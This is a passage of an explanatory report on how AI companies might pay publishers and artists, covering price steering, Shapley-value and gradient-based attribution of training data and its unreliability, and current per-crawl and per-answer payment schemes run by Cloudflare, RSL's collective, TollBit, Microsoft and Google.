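The charge makes 600,000 answers slightly worse than they could be, although using the articles for them would have cost the publisher almost nothing. Cutting the price to 0.2 cents would bring those uses back, but the publisher would then earn at most $2,000. The lump sum avoids this waste, but the publisher earns nothing extra when the chatbot becomes more popular.

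Music provides evidence that buyers can shift their choices in this way. The online radio service Pandora, which picks songs for its listeners, ran experiments in which it raised or lowered each major record company's share of plays. According to the Copyright Royalty Judges, changes of 15% in either direction had no statistically significant effect on how much people listened to Pandora, though changes of 30% did for two of the three companies. Pandora had also agreed with Merlin, which represents independent labels, to play more of their music in return for a lower rate.

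The judges welcomed this "steering" as a form of price competition. In their example, a label with 10% of plays cuts its rate by a tenth and gets 15% of plays, which would raise its income by 35%. Labels can't all gain plays at once, but the threat of losing them gives each a reason to keep its price down. SoundExchange replied that Pandora hadn't tested how listeners would react if they knew about the steering. It also noted that record companies could ban steering by contract or demand a lump sum, which an economist for the broadcasters agreed would remove the incentive to steer.

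An AI company probably has more freedom than Pandora to steer toward cheaper sources, because many websites report the same facts. It has less freedom when a user asks what a particular newspaper said, just as a music service can't easily substitute another song for one a listener requests. Publishers with exclusive reporting could therefore charge more per answer than those whose facts are available elsewhere. Supertab, a company that helps publishers charge AI agents, warns against setting prices too high, according to The Rebooting.

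The effect on training takes longer. If a company must pay each time it includes an article in a training run, it may replace the article with older text that is out of copyright or with text written by another AI model. If it instead pays for the article's influence on each answer, it can't avoid the charge by switching sources once it has trained a model on the article, but it can leave the article out of the training data for its next model.

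Most large buyers have chosen a predictable cost. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) examined 78 deals and found that large ones mostly set a fixed fee for access over a limited time. News publishers' contracts, as far as the parties have disclosed them, don't appear to tie payments to later use, retraining or revenue, according to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). A start-up might prefer to pay royalties, a share of what a model later earns. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes them for buyers who are short of cash or unsure how well the model will do.

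Some payments can grow without discouraging use. If a company must pay a fixed share of all its revenue, using an article one more time doesn't add to its bill. But if the share applies only to revenue from answers that used licensed work, the company again has a reason to avoid that work. *When Search Eats the Web* suggests a licence fee that rises with the amount of new material a publisher produces. Each extra use is also free under this fee, though it could reward publishers for producing more articles of lower quality.

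### Does the cost disappear or move?

There is a good case that Szabo's objection doesn't apply. He was explaining why people don't buy, and AI companies can buy with little thought, as advertisers and cloud customers do. Contributors have more to think about, but they can ignore a tiresome royalty statement and still receive the money, whereas a reader who finds a payment tiresome closes the page and the sale is lost.

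Another part of Szabo's paper supports the opposite view. Szabo thought market prices work only if both buyer and seller can connect a charge to the value behind it, so that they can adjust what they do. A writer who can't tell why a payment fell from $10 to $8 can't adjust the price or the writing, or decide whether to complain. The buyer and seller also have to agree on a price, and Szabo ranked negotiation as the most mentally demanding way to set one. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 content licensing deals with AI companies by April 2026, a tiny number compared with the websites crawlers visit.

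Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents should negotiate for creators. This would make bargaining much cheaper, but they warn that agents could also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. Project Deal suggests that unequal agents are a further problem. When a stronger model sold to a weaker one, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model. A writer with a cheap agent would be negotiating with a company that can use its best model, and might never notice the disadvantage.

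The second case is right about the costs, but they are unlikely to stop AI companies from buying, even though Szabo predicted that they would stop shoppers. They are more likely to leave small contributors with poor terms and unchecked usage counts, unless enough contributors share the expense of bargaining and auditing.

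## Can the contribution of one training item be measured?

No log records how much a training item influenced an answer, so anyone who pays for influence has to rely on an estimate. Researchers can produce sensible estimates for a few large and very different collections, but their methods are still too unreliable to set the payment for a single article or song.

### What would the model have done without it?

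The usual approach is to ask what a model would have produced if it had never trained on an item. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version, in which items are influential if removing them from training would stop the model from generating the same output.

Few items would pass that test on their own. Serrà and colleagues at Sony AI trained image generators, then retrained them from scratch without a random 40% of the pictures. When the old and new models started from the same random noise, they produced very similar images. Removing one picture would presumably change even less, unless the model had memorised it. The models were small and made images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Commercial generators may behave differently, but they also train on far more pictures, so each picture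 probably matters less.

Most methods therefore look for small changes in probability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a particular answer, and an otherwise identical model trained without one particular article has a 1.9% chance. The article's contribution to that answer is the difference, 0.1 percentage points.

Measuring one item's contribution directly means training a second model without it, so measuring every item's takes one training run per item. The developers of Olmo 3 had 38.7 billion web documents left after their first filters. Even if each training run took only an hour, leaving out each document in turn would take about 4.4 million years. Even small checks take a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its estimates by retraining, or nearly eight months on a single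 chip.

Retraining doesn't give a definite answer either, because training is partly random. A developer who trains twice on the same data in a different order gets two different models. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that variation from this randomness can't be attributed to any of the data. It proposes holding the random choices fixed, so that two models differ only because of their data. The result then applies only to one model, and a researcher who wants a more general answer has to average the results from many models.

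### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Researchers call the comparison with and without one item "leave-one-out". If *v* measures the value of a model trained on a given set of data, an item's score is *v*(all items) minus *v*(all items except that one). This method works well for an item that nothing else can replace, but badly for duplicates.

Suppose A and B each hold a copy of the same report, and C holds a different one. A and B's report adds 60 to the model's value, whether the developer trains on one copy or both. C's report adds 40, for a total of 100. Without A's copy, the developer still has B's, so the value stays at 100 and leave-one-out pays A nothing. It pays B nothing for the same reason and pays C 40, so nobody receives the 60 that A and B's report added.

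The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in the early 1950s. Each contributor receives the value they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order of joining. A adds 60 in the half of the orders where A joins before B, and nothing in the other half, because B has already supplied the report. A's average is therefore 30, and so is B's. C adds 40 in every order, so the payments total 100.

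*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) gives the general formula. With *n* contributors, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is the sum, over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, of

[ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here |*S*| is the number of contributors in the group *S*, and *n*! is the number of orders in which everyone can join. The first bracket is the chance that the members of *S*, and nobody else, join before *i*. The second is what *i* then adds. The group that joins before A can be empty (probability 1/3), only B (1/6), only C (1/6), or both B and C (1/3). A adds 60, 0, 60 and 0 in these cases, so the sum is 20 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 30.

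Leave-one-out pays more than the Shapley value when items are useful only together. Suppose a French text and its English translation are worth 60 as a pair and nothing separately. Removing either one loses the whole 60, so leave-one-out would pay each owner 60, which adds up to twice what the pair is worth. The Shapley value would pay each owner 30.

### Copies, common facts and false names

Payment by Shapley value rewards duplicates, so it also gives people a reason to create them. If A submits a second copy of the report under another name, there are now three interchangeable copies. Each earns 20, so A receives 40 for the two A owns.

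| | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Shapley value after A adds a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total paid | 40 | 100 | 100 |

The model is no better than before, but A has taken 10 from B. With nine copies, A would get 54 and B would get 6. Leave-one-out doesn't reward making copies, but it lets a rival do more damage. If A held the only copy, it would earn 60. B could reduce that to nothing by submitting a duplicate, although B would earn nothing either.

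The same arithmetic applies to facts that many people have published. If 1,000 websites report an election result that adds 60 to the model's value, and any one site would have been enough, the Shapley value assigns each site 0.06. That seems reasonable for common knowledge. Wührl and colleagues argue that facts like "grass is green" need no attribution, while newsworthy claims do. But if one newspaper uncovered a story and 999 sites rewrote it, the newspaper would also get 0.06.

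*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an "asymmetric" Shapley value, under which exact copies receive nothing, the original keeps its full payment, and someone who improves the data still earns a share. This would solve the newspaper's problem if a trustworthy record showed which version came first.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no rule can pay every registered account its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by using several accounts. The proof doesn't depend on copied data. Suppose A and B hold data that is worth 60 combined and nothing separately, so each earns 30. If A splits its data between two accounts so that the model needs both, the three accounts are equally essential and earn 20 each, which gives A 40.

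Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group similar items, keep one item from each group, and calculate payments for groups instead of accounts. They tested this on a simple classification program with eight data providers, with 60 examples each. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a provider who duplicated examples and spread them over extra accounts earned 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly, compared with 0.96 times under the grouped version. Near-duplicates gave the same result.

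Grouping similar data didn't help when a provider split different examples among three accounts. The provider still earned about 1.6 times the honest payment, because nothing in the data connected the accounts. Only knowing who owned the accounts solved the problem. Loosening the definition of "similar" raised the gain to 1.84 times, because it merged data from unrelated providers. The right definition also differed between pictures and text. A payment system would therefore need to check identities as well as content, as collecting societies do when they register members.

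### The 2024 plan to share royalties by Shapley value

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to turn the Shapley value into royalties for AI output. When a model writes or draws, there is often no correct answer to score, so the paper measures value by the probability that a model would generate the output the user received. If a model trained without Monet's paintings would be much less likely to produce a certain picture, Monet's paintings contributed to that picture.

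They measure value as the logarithm of this probability relative to that of a baseline model trained only on public-domain work. Suppose the baseline has a one in a million chance of producing a short text. Adding only A's data raises the chance to one in 1,000, adding only B's raises it to one in 100,000, and adding both raises it to one in 100. In powers of ten above the baseline, A's data is worth 3, B's is worth 1 and the two together are worth 4. The Shapley values are 3 and 1, so A gets 75% of the royalty and B gets 25%.

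In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on a large art collection without the works of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They then trained it further on different combinations of the four artists, of which there are 16, counting the one with no artists. For a picture in one artist's style, that artist received the largest share of the money. When a prompt mixed styles, the artists it named split the money. A test with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google gave similar results.

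They also tested a language model with 410 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Five collections of text stood in for copyright owners. For text in the style of a medical abstract, medical abstracts scored highest, followed by full medical papers. Proceedings of the European Parliament, many of them in other languages, got a negative score, which the payment rule would treat as zero.

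These results show that the method can tell Monet from Rembrandt, which is easier than distinguishing two landscape painters of the same school, or thousands of them. In the experiments, when a prompt had nothing to do with any of the four owners, the payment rule split the royalty almost equally among them. Wang and colleagues considered this sensible, but the shares always add up to 100%, so the rule would pay out the same total for an output that drew almost nothing from the owners' work as for a close imitation of one of them. A working version would need to reduce the total when the combined contribution is small.

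The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the number of combinations doubles with each new owner. Ten owners make 1,024 combinations, and 30 make over a billion. Wang and colleagues suggested calculating shares for only a sample of outputs, or estimating the values during a single training run. They expected the plan to work best with a handful of owners, and warned that payments for very small sources would be tiny and noisy. They also assumed that owners wouldn't cheat.

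Later work has taken up some of these problems. Burnat and Davidson dealt with cheating. The start-up Parallel uses the Shapley value commercially in Index, which pays publishers and other sources when AI agents use their work, according to *Compensation Design* (2026). Parallel runs a search engine for agents, so it pays for sources that an agent consults rather than for training data. The Shapley value is far easier to calculate in this case, because if an agent consulted five documents, a company could in principle rerun the task with all 32 combinations without retraining anything.

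### Estimating influence from gradients

Most researchers try to predict, without retraining the model, how removing a training item would affect it. The best-known tool is the influence function, which compares the direction in which an item shifted the model's parameters with the direction that would make a given answer more likely.

Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, and raising the first by 3 and the second by 1 would make the answer more likely. These changes, (3, 1), come from a gradient. Suppose the same calculation for a training article shows that training on it would change the numbers by (2, −1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3×2 + 1×(−1) = 5. The positive score means that training on the article made the answer more likely. An article that changed the numbers by (−1, 2) would score 3×(−1) + 1×2 = −1, meaning it made the answer slightly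 less likely.

Real models have billions of numbers, and changing one alters the effect of changing others. The full formula corrects for this:

influence = (answer's gradient) × *H*⁻¹ × (article's gradient).

*H* is a table of how the model's error responds to changes in each pair of the model's numbers. For a model with four billion numbers, it would have 16 billion billion entries, so nobody calculates it in full. EK-FAC, LoGra and TRAK are methods of approximating it. Another method, TracIn, compares gradients at several points during training instead of only at the end.

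All of these methods take much less compute than retraining, but contributors still have an incentive to duplicate their data. An exact duplicate has the same gradient as the original and gets the same score, so if a pool of money were divided in proportion to score, a contributor with two copies would be paid for both.

They can also miss what a model has learned best. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. At 99% confidence, only a hundredth of the signal remains. The few words that state a fact can therefore count for less than the ordinary prose around them. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its highest-scoring words instead of its average. With both changes, the share of source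 documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points in their tests.

Another approach is to make a copy of the model forget one of the model's outputs. Serrà and colleagues copy an image generator and train the copy to get worse at one generated picture while still training it on the original data. They then credit the training pictures that the copy has also become worse at. This takes a round of extra training for each output, which is far less than a full training run for each training item. The method beat earlier ones on three collections of images, though Serrà and colleagues consider existing methods too unreliable for practical uses such as royalties.

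### Searching for likeness

The simplest method is to look for training items that resemble the output. For text, a program can count shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. For music, a program turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes how it sounds, then looks for the recordings with the most similar lists. Neither approach requires access to the model.

But similarity to an output does not show that an item influenced it. A song released after training ended can't have influenced an output, but it might still be the closest match. A band that copied the Beatles might match better than the Beatles do. A model can also learn something general from a song, such as how a chorus usually follows a verse, without producing anything that sounds like that song. *Computational Copyright* (2023), which proposes a royalty system for AI music based on estimated cause, found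 that similarity could pick out the most influential recordings but missed the broader contribution of the rest.

Similarity search also often fails to find sources. Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, trained three music generators further on a few chosen clips, then searched for those clips among about 228,000 others. The best of four search programs placed about 40% of the right clips in its top ten. Averaged over all four, the figure was 47% when the clips shared an instrument, 31% when they shared an artist, which is the case that matters most for royalties, and 10% when they shared only a genre. Success fell from 31% to 21% when the generator learned from six clips instead of three, and real generators learn from far more.

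### How reliable are the estimates?

Researchers can check an estimate only when they already know the answer. Yu and colleagues trained a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When a single document stated a fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated the same fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success fell from 70% to 45%. Such repetition would be normal on the web, where thousands of pages state the same fact. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's success to almost zero.

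Plain word matching did well in this test because the invented facts contained unusual names. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed such clues, and the gradient methods did better than word matching there. Methods that depend on wording also do poorly on indirect questions. *DataDignity* (2026) tested a trained scoring program on four models with one to three billion parameters. The program ranked the source document in its top ten for about 77% of straightforward questions but only 14% to 22% of indirect ones.

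A payment depends on the size of each document's score, so finding the right documents isn't enough to set one. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such scores with a music generator trained on the catalogues of 22 artists. They trained 22 more versions, each without one artist, and measured how much worse each version was at predicting 200 generated pieces. They compared these measurements with the estimates from EK-FAC and a related method, D-TRAK.

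The two methods were about equally good at ranking the artists, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. At a fixed price per point, artists would have earned roughly 1,000 times as much under one method as under the other. A pool would cancel out any difference in scale that applied equally to everyone, but it couldn't fix scores that tended to fall as an artist's real contribution rose. This happened for six of the 22 artists with EK-FAC and three with D-TRAK.

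Zhang and colleagues also worked out how much of an artist's pay should depend on such scores. They recommend a royalty rate of *I*/*α*, where *I* measures how well the score tracks the true contribution, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect accuracy, and *α* measures how much the artist dislikes unpredictable income. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. For a typical artist in the test, *I* was around 0.05. With *α* at 2, the royalty would be about 2.4% of the revenue that the scores credited to that artist. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores precise enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. In a second test, with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies as notes, none did.

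They estimate that the signal would have to be 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise to achieve even half the benefit of perfect scores. Their formula also assumes that someone values matching pay to contribution for its own sake. In their model, a company that cared only about profit would pay a fixed fee however good the scores were, because artists would want extra money for accepting an uncertain income.

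Estimates can also change when a developer repeats the training. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested this with models that make predictions from tables of data. The rankings from four methods had consistency scores between 0.70 and 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Grouping items by source raised the scores only slightly, to between 0.72 and 0.91. Consistency doesn't imply accuracy, and two methods can each be consistent while disagreeing about who deserves credit. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) found that some scores for music pointed to nearly the same tracks whatever the model had generated. Such scores would look very stable, but payments based on them would go to the same few owners every time.

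Developers, as well as contributors, might manipulate the scores. Keating and colleagues showed that a developer could lower authors' measured share through ordinary adjustments to a finished model, without altering the authors' work, breaking the payment rules or knowing which method the auditor used. In a small model trained on 20 popular books, 15 of them eligible for payment, the authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 cents when measured with TRAK and to 60 cents with LoGra.

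The change that cut payments most also lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text from 68% to 48%. A commercial developer might not accept that loss, but a milder version still reduced the authors' share to 47 cents under TRAK, with accuracy at 58%. With the milder version, another AI model also recognised the books' styles in the output more often than before. An auditor would also find it hard to prove bad intent, since developers have other reasons to make the same adjustments.

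All of these tests used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models have more training data, more duplicates and more stages of training, though they could still be easier to analyse. Zhang, who argues for paying providers according to influence, lists estimating influence across all these stages as an unsolved problem.

### What do the attribution companies measure?

Two companies already offer attribution for AI music. Sureel's technology is part of an AI licence from the Swedish collecting society STIM. According to *Sweden's STIM Built an Ecosystem for Training AI Models on Copyrighted Music*, a developer must build the technology into the model during training, when it learns "static attribution vectors". Sureel uses these to help determine what percentage of a generated track to credit to each work. The method is proprietary, and this description doesn't explain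 what the vectors contain or whether the percentages estimate each work's causal effect on the track.

Musical AI, a Canadian company, analyses generated music to identify the licensed works that influenced it, and scores recordings and compositions separately. In July 2026 it became an approved technology partner of SOCAN, the Canadian collecting society. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) compares the intended result to a split sheet, the document on which co-writers record the shares of a song they have agreed on. Musical AI's figures would instead be calculated by software. The partnership hasn't yet created a royalty system.

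No independent test of either company's accuracy appears to be public. Their methods may be better than the academic ones, and Sureel has the advantage of observing the training itself. An outside group could check fairly easily by training a model several times, leaving out a different catalogue each time, and asking the company to estimate each catalogue's influence without seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues tested published methods this way with 22 catalogues. Repeating the test with duplicated songs and false accounts would show how well a company's scores resist cheating. A collecting society could ask for such a test before it distributes any money.

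### Is an agreed rule enough?

Supporters of attribution can reply that a payment system doesn't need to identify the true cause of an output, just as ASCAP's members accept radio plays as a proxy for the music played in bars. In a version of this argument, Wührl and colleagues say that creators, users and companies should negotiate what attribution is for and how it should work, one field at a time.

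The reply is right that some of the choices are not factual. In the example with A, B and C, a perfect experiment would show that either copy of the report was enough, but not whether A and B should each get 0 or 30. People have to decide that, and a society's members could vote on it. Wührl and colleagues note that a blanket licence might satisfy creators who mainly want money, while those who want recognition need to see their names attached to particular outputs.

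Still, an agreed rule has to keep working once people know that money depends on it. Few contributors could check an influence score, because that requires the model, the training data and a lot of computing power. Agreement also doesn't stop A from submitting nine copies or a developer from adjusting its model. And people are likely to stop agreeing when they learn that another respected method would give them a much larger share.

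A rule based on something easier to record would avoid many of these problems. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the music company Neutune, consider influence estimates too unreliable for royalties. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, they propose paying for inputs instead. A user of their generator, MixAudio, chooses existing recordings for it to work from, and the system logs each one. To check that these recordings shape the result, the researchers swapped one for another. The generated part kept the same harmony but took on the tone of the new recording.

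The log can't show whether the generator has also copied from its training data. In a separate search for such copies, listeners confirmed one among 994 generated parts, taken from a recording whose owner was missing from the log. That count is a lower bound, because the listeners heard only the parts that software had flagged, and the search left out bass and drums.

This is close to payment for retrieval, and it also fails to pay for training. MixAudio learned to make music from a licensed collection of recordings. If users never choose a particular recording as an input, its owner earns nothing from the log, however much the generator learned from it. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which works they trained on, so that the parties can settle payment for training separately.

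## What happens when AI companies are charged per crawl or per answer?

AI companies can pay per crawl or per answer through several services, most of which opened in 2025 or 2026. These services don't have to measure influence, because they count events that a web server or search system already records. Their operators have published a lot about how payments work but very little about how much publishers have received.

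### How an AI company buys a crawl

Traffic to more than 20% of websites passes through Cloudflare's servers, so Cloudflare can block a crawler before its request reaches the site. When it opened Pay Per Crawl as a private trial in July 2025, it let site owners choose whether to admit each crawler for free, charge it or block it. At first, an owner could set only one price for the whole site.

To pay for crawling, a company registers its crawler with Cloudflare and publishes a cryptographic key. The crawler then signs every request, which stops other bots from posing as it and running up charges for the company.

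A crawler can wait for a 402 response with the price and then repeat its request, or it can include the most it will pay in its first request. If a page costs half a cent, a crawler with a one-cent limit gets the page immediately and is charged half a cent, because Cloudflare charges the site's price, not the crawler's limit. A crawler with a limit of a fifth of a cent gets a 402 response instead of the page and is charged nothing.

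Cloudflare records a charge only when it delivers the page, and it settles with both sides later. An operator without a Cloudflare billing account can't pay, so "charge" has the same effect on its crawler as "block", except that the operator learns from the refusal that it could arrange to pay.

Publishers can check these charges against their own server logs. That is the method's main attraction, according to a guide for Prebid, an organisation that makes advertising software. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the guide, which describes Pay Per Crawl as still in closed beta in November 2026, 16 months after it began. By then, site owners could charge different prices for different content, with a minimum of a tenth of a cent. Cloudflare had not published its own share of the money or named any crawler that pays, so outsiders can't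 tell whether a large AI company has ever spent a meaningful amount this way.

At the minimum price, a million crawls would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare's share. Charges this small could add up to a large bill for a developer while paying each site little. The 252.6 billion web documents that Olmo 3's developers started with would have cost about $253 million, and a website with 10,000 pages among them would have received $10. About 85% of the money would have gone to pages that the first filters removed, because the developers would have paid for each page before knowing whether it was useful.

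### Cloudflare's turn to Pay Per Use

In July 2026, Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value" and announced that Cloudflare would start turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. Over half of well-behaved bots' crawling re-fetches pages that haven't changed, and a site can earn money from those fetches under Pay Per Crawl. If a site makes $100 a month from crawls and half of them find nothing new, telling crawlers which pages have changed would cut its income to $50, though its articles are as useful as before.

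Cloudflare is working on signals that tell crawlers which pages have changed. Its research programme covers only search, and Conroy says that it shares no content and that none of its data is used to train foundation models. By November 2026, OpenAI was paying for hints about which pages had changed, according to Cloudflare's chief executive in Southern's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (2026). Avoiding unnecessary crawls saves money for both AI companies and sites, but it also reduces what sites can earn from a charge per crawl.

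Cloudflare began with two trials. In one, the search company Ceramic.ai pays participating sites each time their content appears in its search results. A page can appear there without being useful, since an AI system might read the list and ignore the page. Sites in the trial also learn which queries led to their pages, which snippet appeared and how highly it ranked on average.

The other trial, with You.com, lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them, without committing in advance. Blendle sold something similar to human readers. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either trial.

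Cloudflare's Pay Per Use entered beta on September 30, 2026. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payment (*Pay Per Use*, 2026). Charging per use is closer than charging per crawl to what publishers want, but AI companies count the uses themselves, so publishers again face the problem of auditing those counts.

### Really Simple Licensing and its collective

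Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, launched in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed in December. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. RSL lets a site add a line to that file pointing to a licence, which lists the permitted uses and their prices. A recipe site could let search engines in for free, charge for each AI answer that uses a recipe and refuse all training. It could also ask for payment each time a developer trains on its recipes, but only the developer would know when a payment was due.

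AI companies can ignore a posted price, so RSL's founders also set up a nonprofit collective to negotiate for many publishers at once, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. The collective went 14 months without a paying AI company. In November 2026 it took the name Internet Licensing Collective and signed its first licensee, Yahoo (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). More than 3,000 media brands took part at the launch (Seyfferth, 2026, *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*).

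Yahoo is a friendly first customer, because it is also a publisher and supported RSL from the start. Under its licence, Yahoo pays publishers when Scout, its AI search engine, uses their content in its responses. When Yahoo signed, no leading model developer had a licence from the collective.

RSL's format allows a price for every crawl or answer, but Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue. Doug Leeds, one of the collective's founders, wouldn't tell Guaglione the amount but said the percentage rises as a licensee's revenue grows. At made-up rates, for example, a start-up with $1 million in revenue might pay 1%, or $10,000, while a company with $1 billion might pay 5%, or $50 million. This should make it easier for new companies to enter the market, though it also gives companies a reason to argue about which revenue counts.

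The collective then divides the fee according to how a product used each publisher's content. An excerpt in Deck's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (2026) lists factors including grounding (basing an answer on a source), retrieval, display and whether the product credits the publisher. Content used only to check a fact might earn less. The weights given to these factors resemble the credits in ASCAP's formula, and small changes to them could move a lot of money between publishers. Leeds compared the system to Spotify's, but pointed out that web content varies much more than songs do.

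On the day of Yahoo's deal, the analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Guaglione reports that the firm used OpenAI's and Anthropic's current revenue and a model that includes scaling laws, which relate the amount of training data to an AI system's performance. No company is known to have agreed to a share that large. The estimate also relies partly on the value of data in training, while the collective's only known licence is for search.

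### Other marketplaces and payments by agents

TollBit also charges AI companies for access to pages. Each publisher sets a price and keeps all of it, because the AI company pays TollBit's fee on top. This makes TollBit's split clearer than Cloudflare's, but neither company appears to have published the total it has paid to publishers.

ProRata, which runs an AI answer service called Gist, shares revenue instead. It estimates how much each source contributed to an answer and gives publishers half of the revenue, divided according to those estimates. If an answer brings in two cents and one article contributed 30% of the answer, the article's publisher gets 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3 cents. The estimates cover only the documents ProRata's system retrieved for the answer, not training data. Publishers still depend on ProRata's estimates, and half of a small service's revenue may not be much.

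Microsoft opened a publisher marketplace in February 2026, where publishers offer terms for using their content to ground AI answers and buyers pay according to use. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) finds that the companies' schemes differ in how they pay, what they report and how much control site owners have. Microsoft has an advantage over a start-up because it also runs Copilot, an AI assistant that can buy from the marketplace. There seems to be no public figure for publishers' total earnings from the marketplace.

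AI agents can also make payments themselves. The x402 protocol, named after the status code, lets an agent receive a price, attach a signed payment in stablecoins and get what it requested. Amazon's cloud business lets site owners charge per request in a similar way, also in stablecoins, according to Rijo's summary of the Prebid guide. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents, with identification optional, as Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*.

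Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway, which uses x402, entered closed beta in September 2026. Its early sellers, including Ceramic.ai and the investor social network Stocktwits, are charging agents for tokens, tools and access to APIs, the connections through which programs request data or services, according to Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026). These products are more like cloud computing than articles, so charging by use should suit them better.

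Cloudflare, which supports x402, has proposed a version in which an agent commits to pay at the time of each request and settles later, by card, bank or stablecoin. That would turn many of these micropayments back into metered billing.

### What publishers have received

The most detailed payment figures come from a Google pilot that is separate from these marketplaces. Google pays websites when their pages contribute to its AI search answers or its Gemini app. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes the program as quietly growing. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures, which The Information obtained from people familiar with the pilot.

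About 100 publishers were being paid by September 2026. One that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, a meaningful part of its revenue. A later participant had received around $50,000 to $60,000 in total, and several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Sites about niche subjects such as anime and gaming tend to earn more.

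The figures are second-hand and cover only a few participants, so they are too limited to establish an average. But they show that payment for answers can matter to one publisher and be almost worthless to another in the same scheme.

Google pays for a page only when it contributes significantly while the model is writing the answer. It pays nothing for a page that the system uses only to confirm a fact or links to after writing the answer, but the Internet Licensing Collective might pay something for a fact check.

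Participants in Google's program can see what they have earned but not how Google calculated it. Payments change from month to month without explanation. Several larger publishers have stayed out, hoping Google will make a better offer.

| Scheme | What it charges for | How it divides the money | Published payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Pay Per Crawl | Each page delivered to a crawler | Site's price, less an undisclosed share for Cloudflare | None |
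| Cloudflare Pay Per Use | Uses that AI companies report | Depends on the AI company's payment model | None |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Blanket access for AI search | By weighted uses of each publisher's content | None; Yahoo's fee is undisclosed |
| TollBit | Each page an AI company accesses | Publisher keeps its price; buyer pays a fee on top | No total |
| ProRata | Answers, through a share of revenue | Half to publishers, by estimated contribution | No total |
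| Microsoft's marketplace | Use of content in AI answers | By use, on the publisher's terms | No total |
| Monetization Gateway (x402) | Each request by an agent | Seller sets the price | None |
| Google's pilot | Significant contributions to an answer | Undisclosed formula | From under $1,000 over several months to over $1 million a year |

Some of these schemes are only months old, and companies often keep prices private for ordinary commercial reasons, so the payments aren't necessarily small just because the figures are missing. But a service that needs to attract publishers would have a strong reason to advertise large payouts.

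### Do crawlers obey the terms?

A price works only if a crawler can't easily get the page without paying. Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, so an RSL licence posted there won't stop a crawler that ignores it. TollBit found that about 13% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit sells a remedy for this. Its customers also aren't a random sample of websites, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different, and it can't count bots that pass as human visitors.

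Some companies openly refuse to comply. The AI search company Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler in the usual sense and shouldn't face the same restrictions. If companies accept that argument, robots.txt won't cover the retrievals that publishers most want to charge for.

Cloudflare can withhold a page, at least from bots it recognises. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains that its "Verified" label requires a bot to identify itself truthfully, obey robots.txt and not try to get around publishers' restrictions. Cloudflare also planned to block training bots by default from pages with advertising, starting September 15, 2026, according to Constantin's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026). The default matters because many site owners never change their settings.

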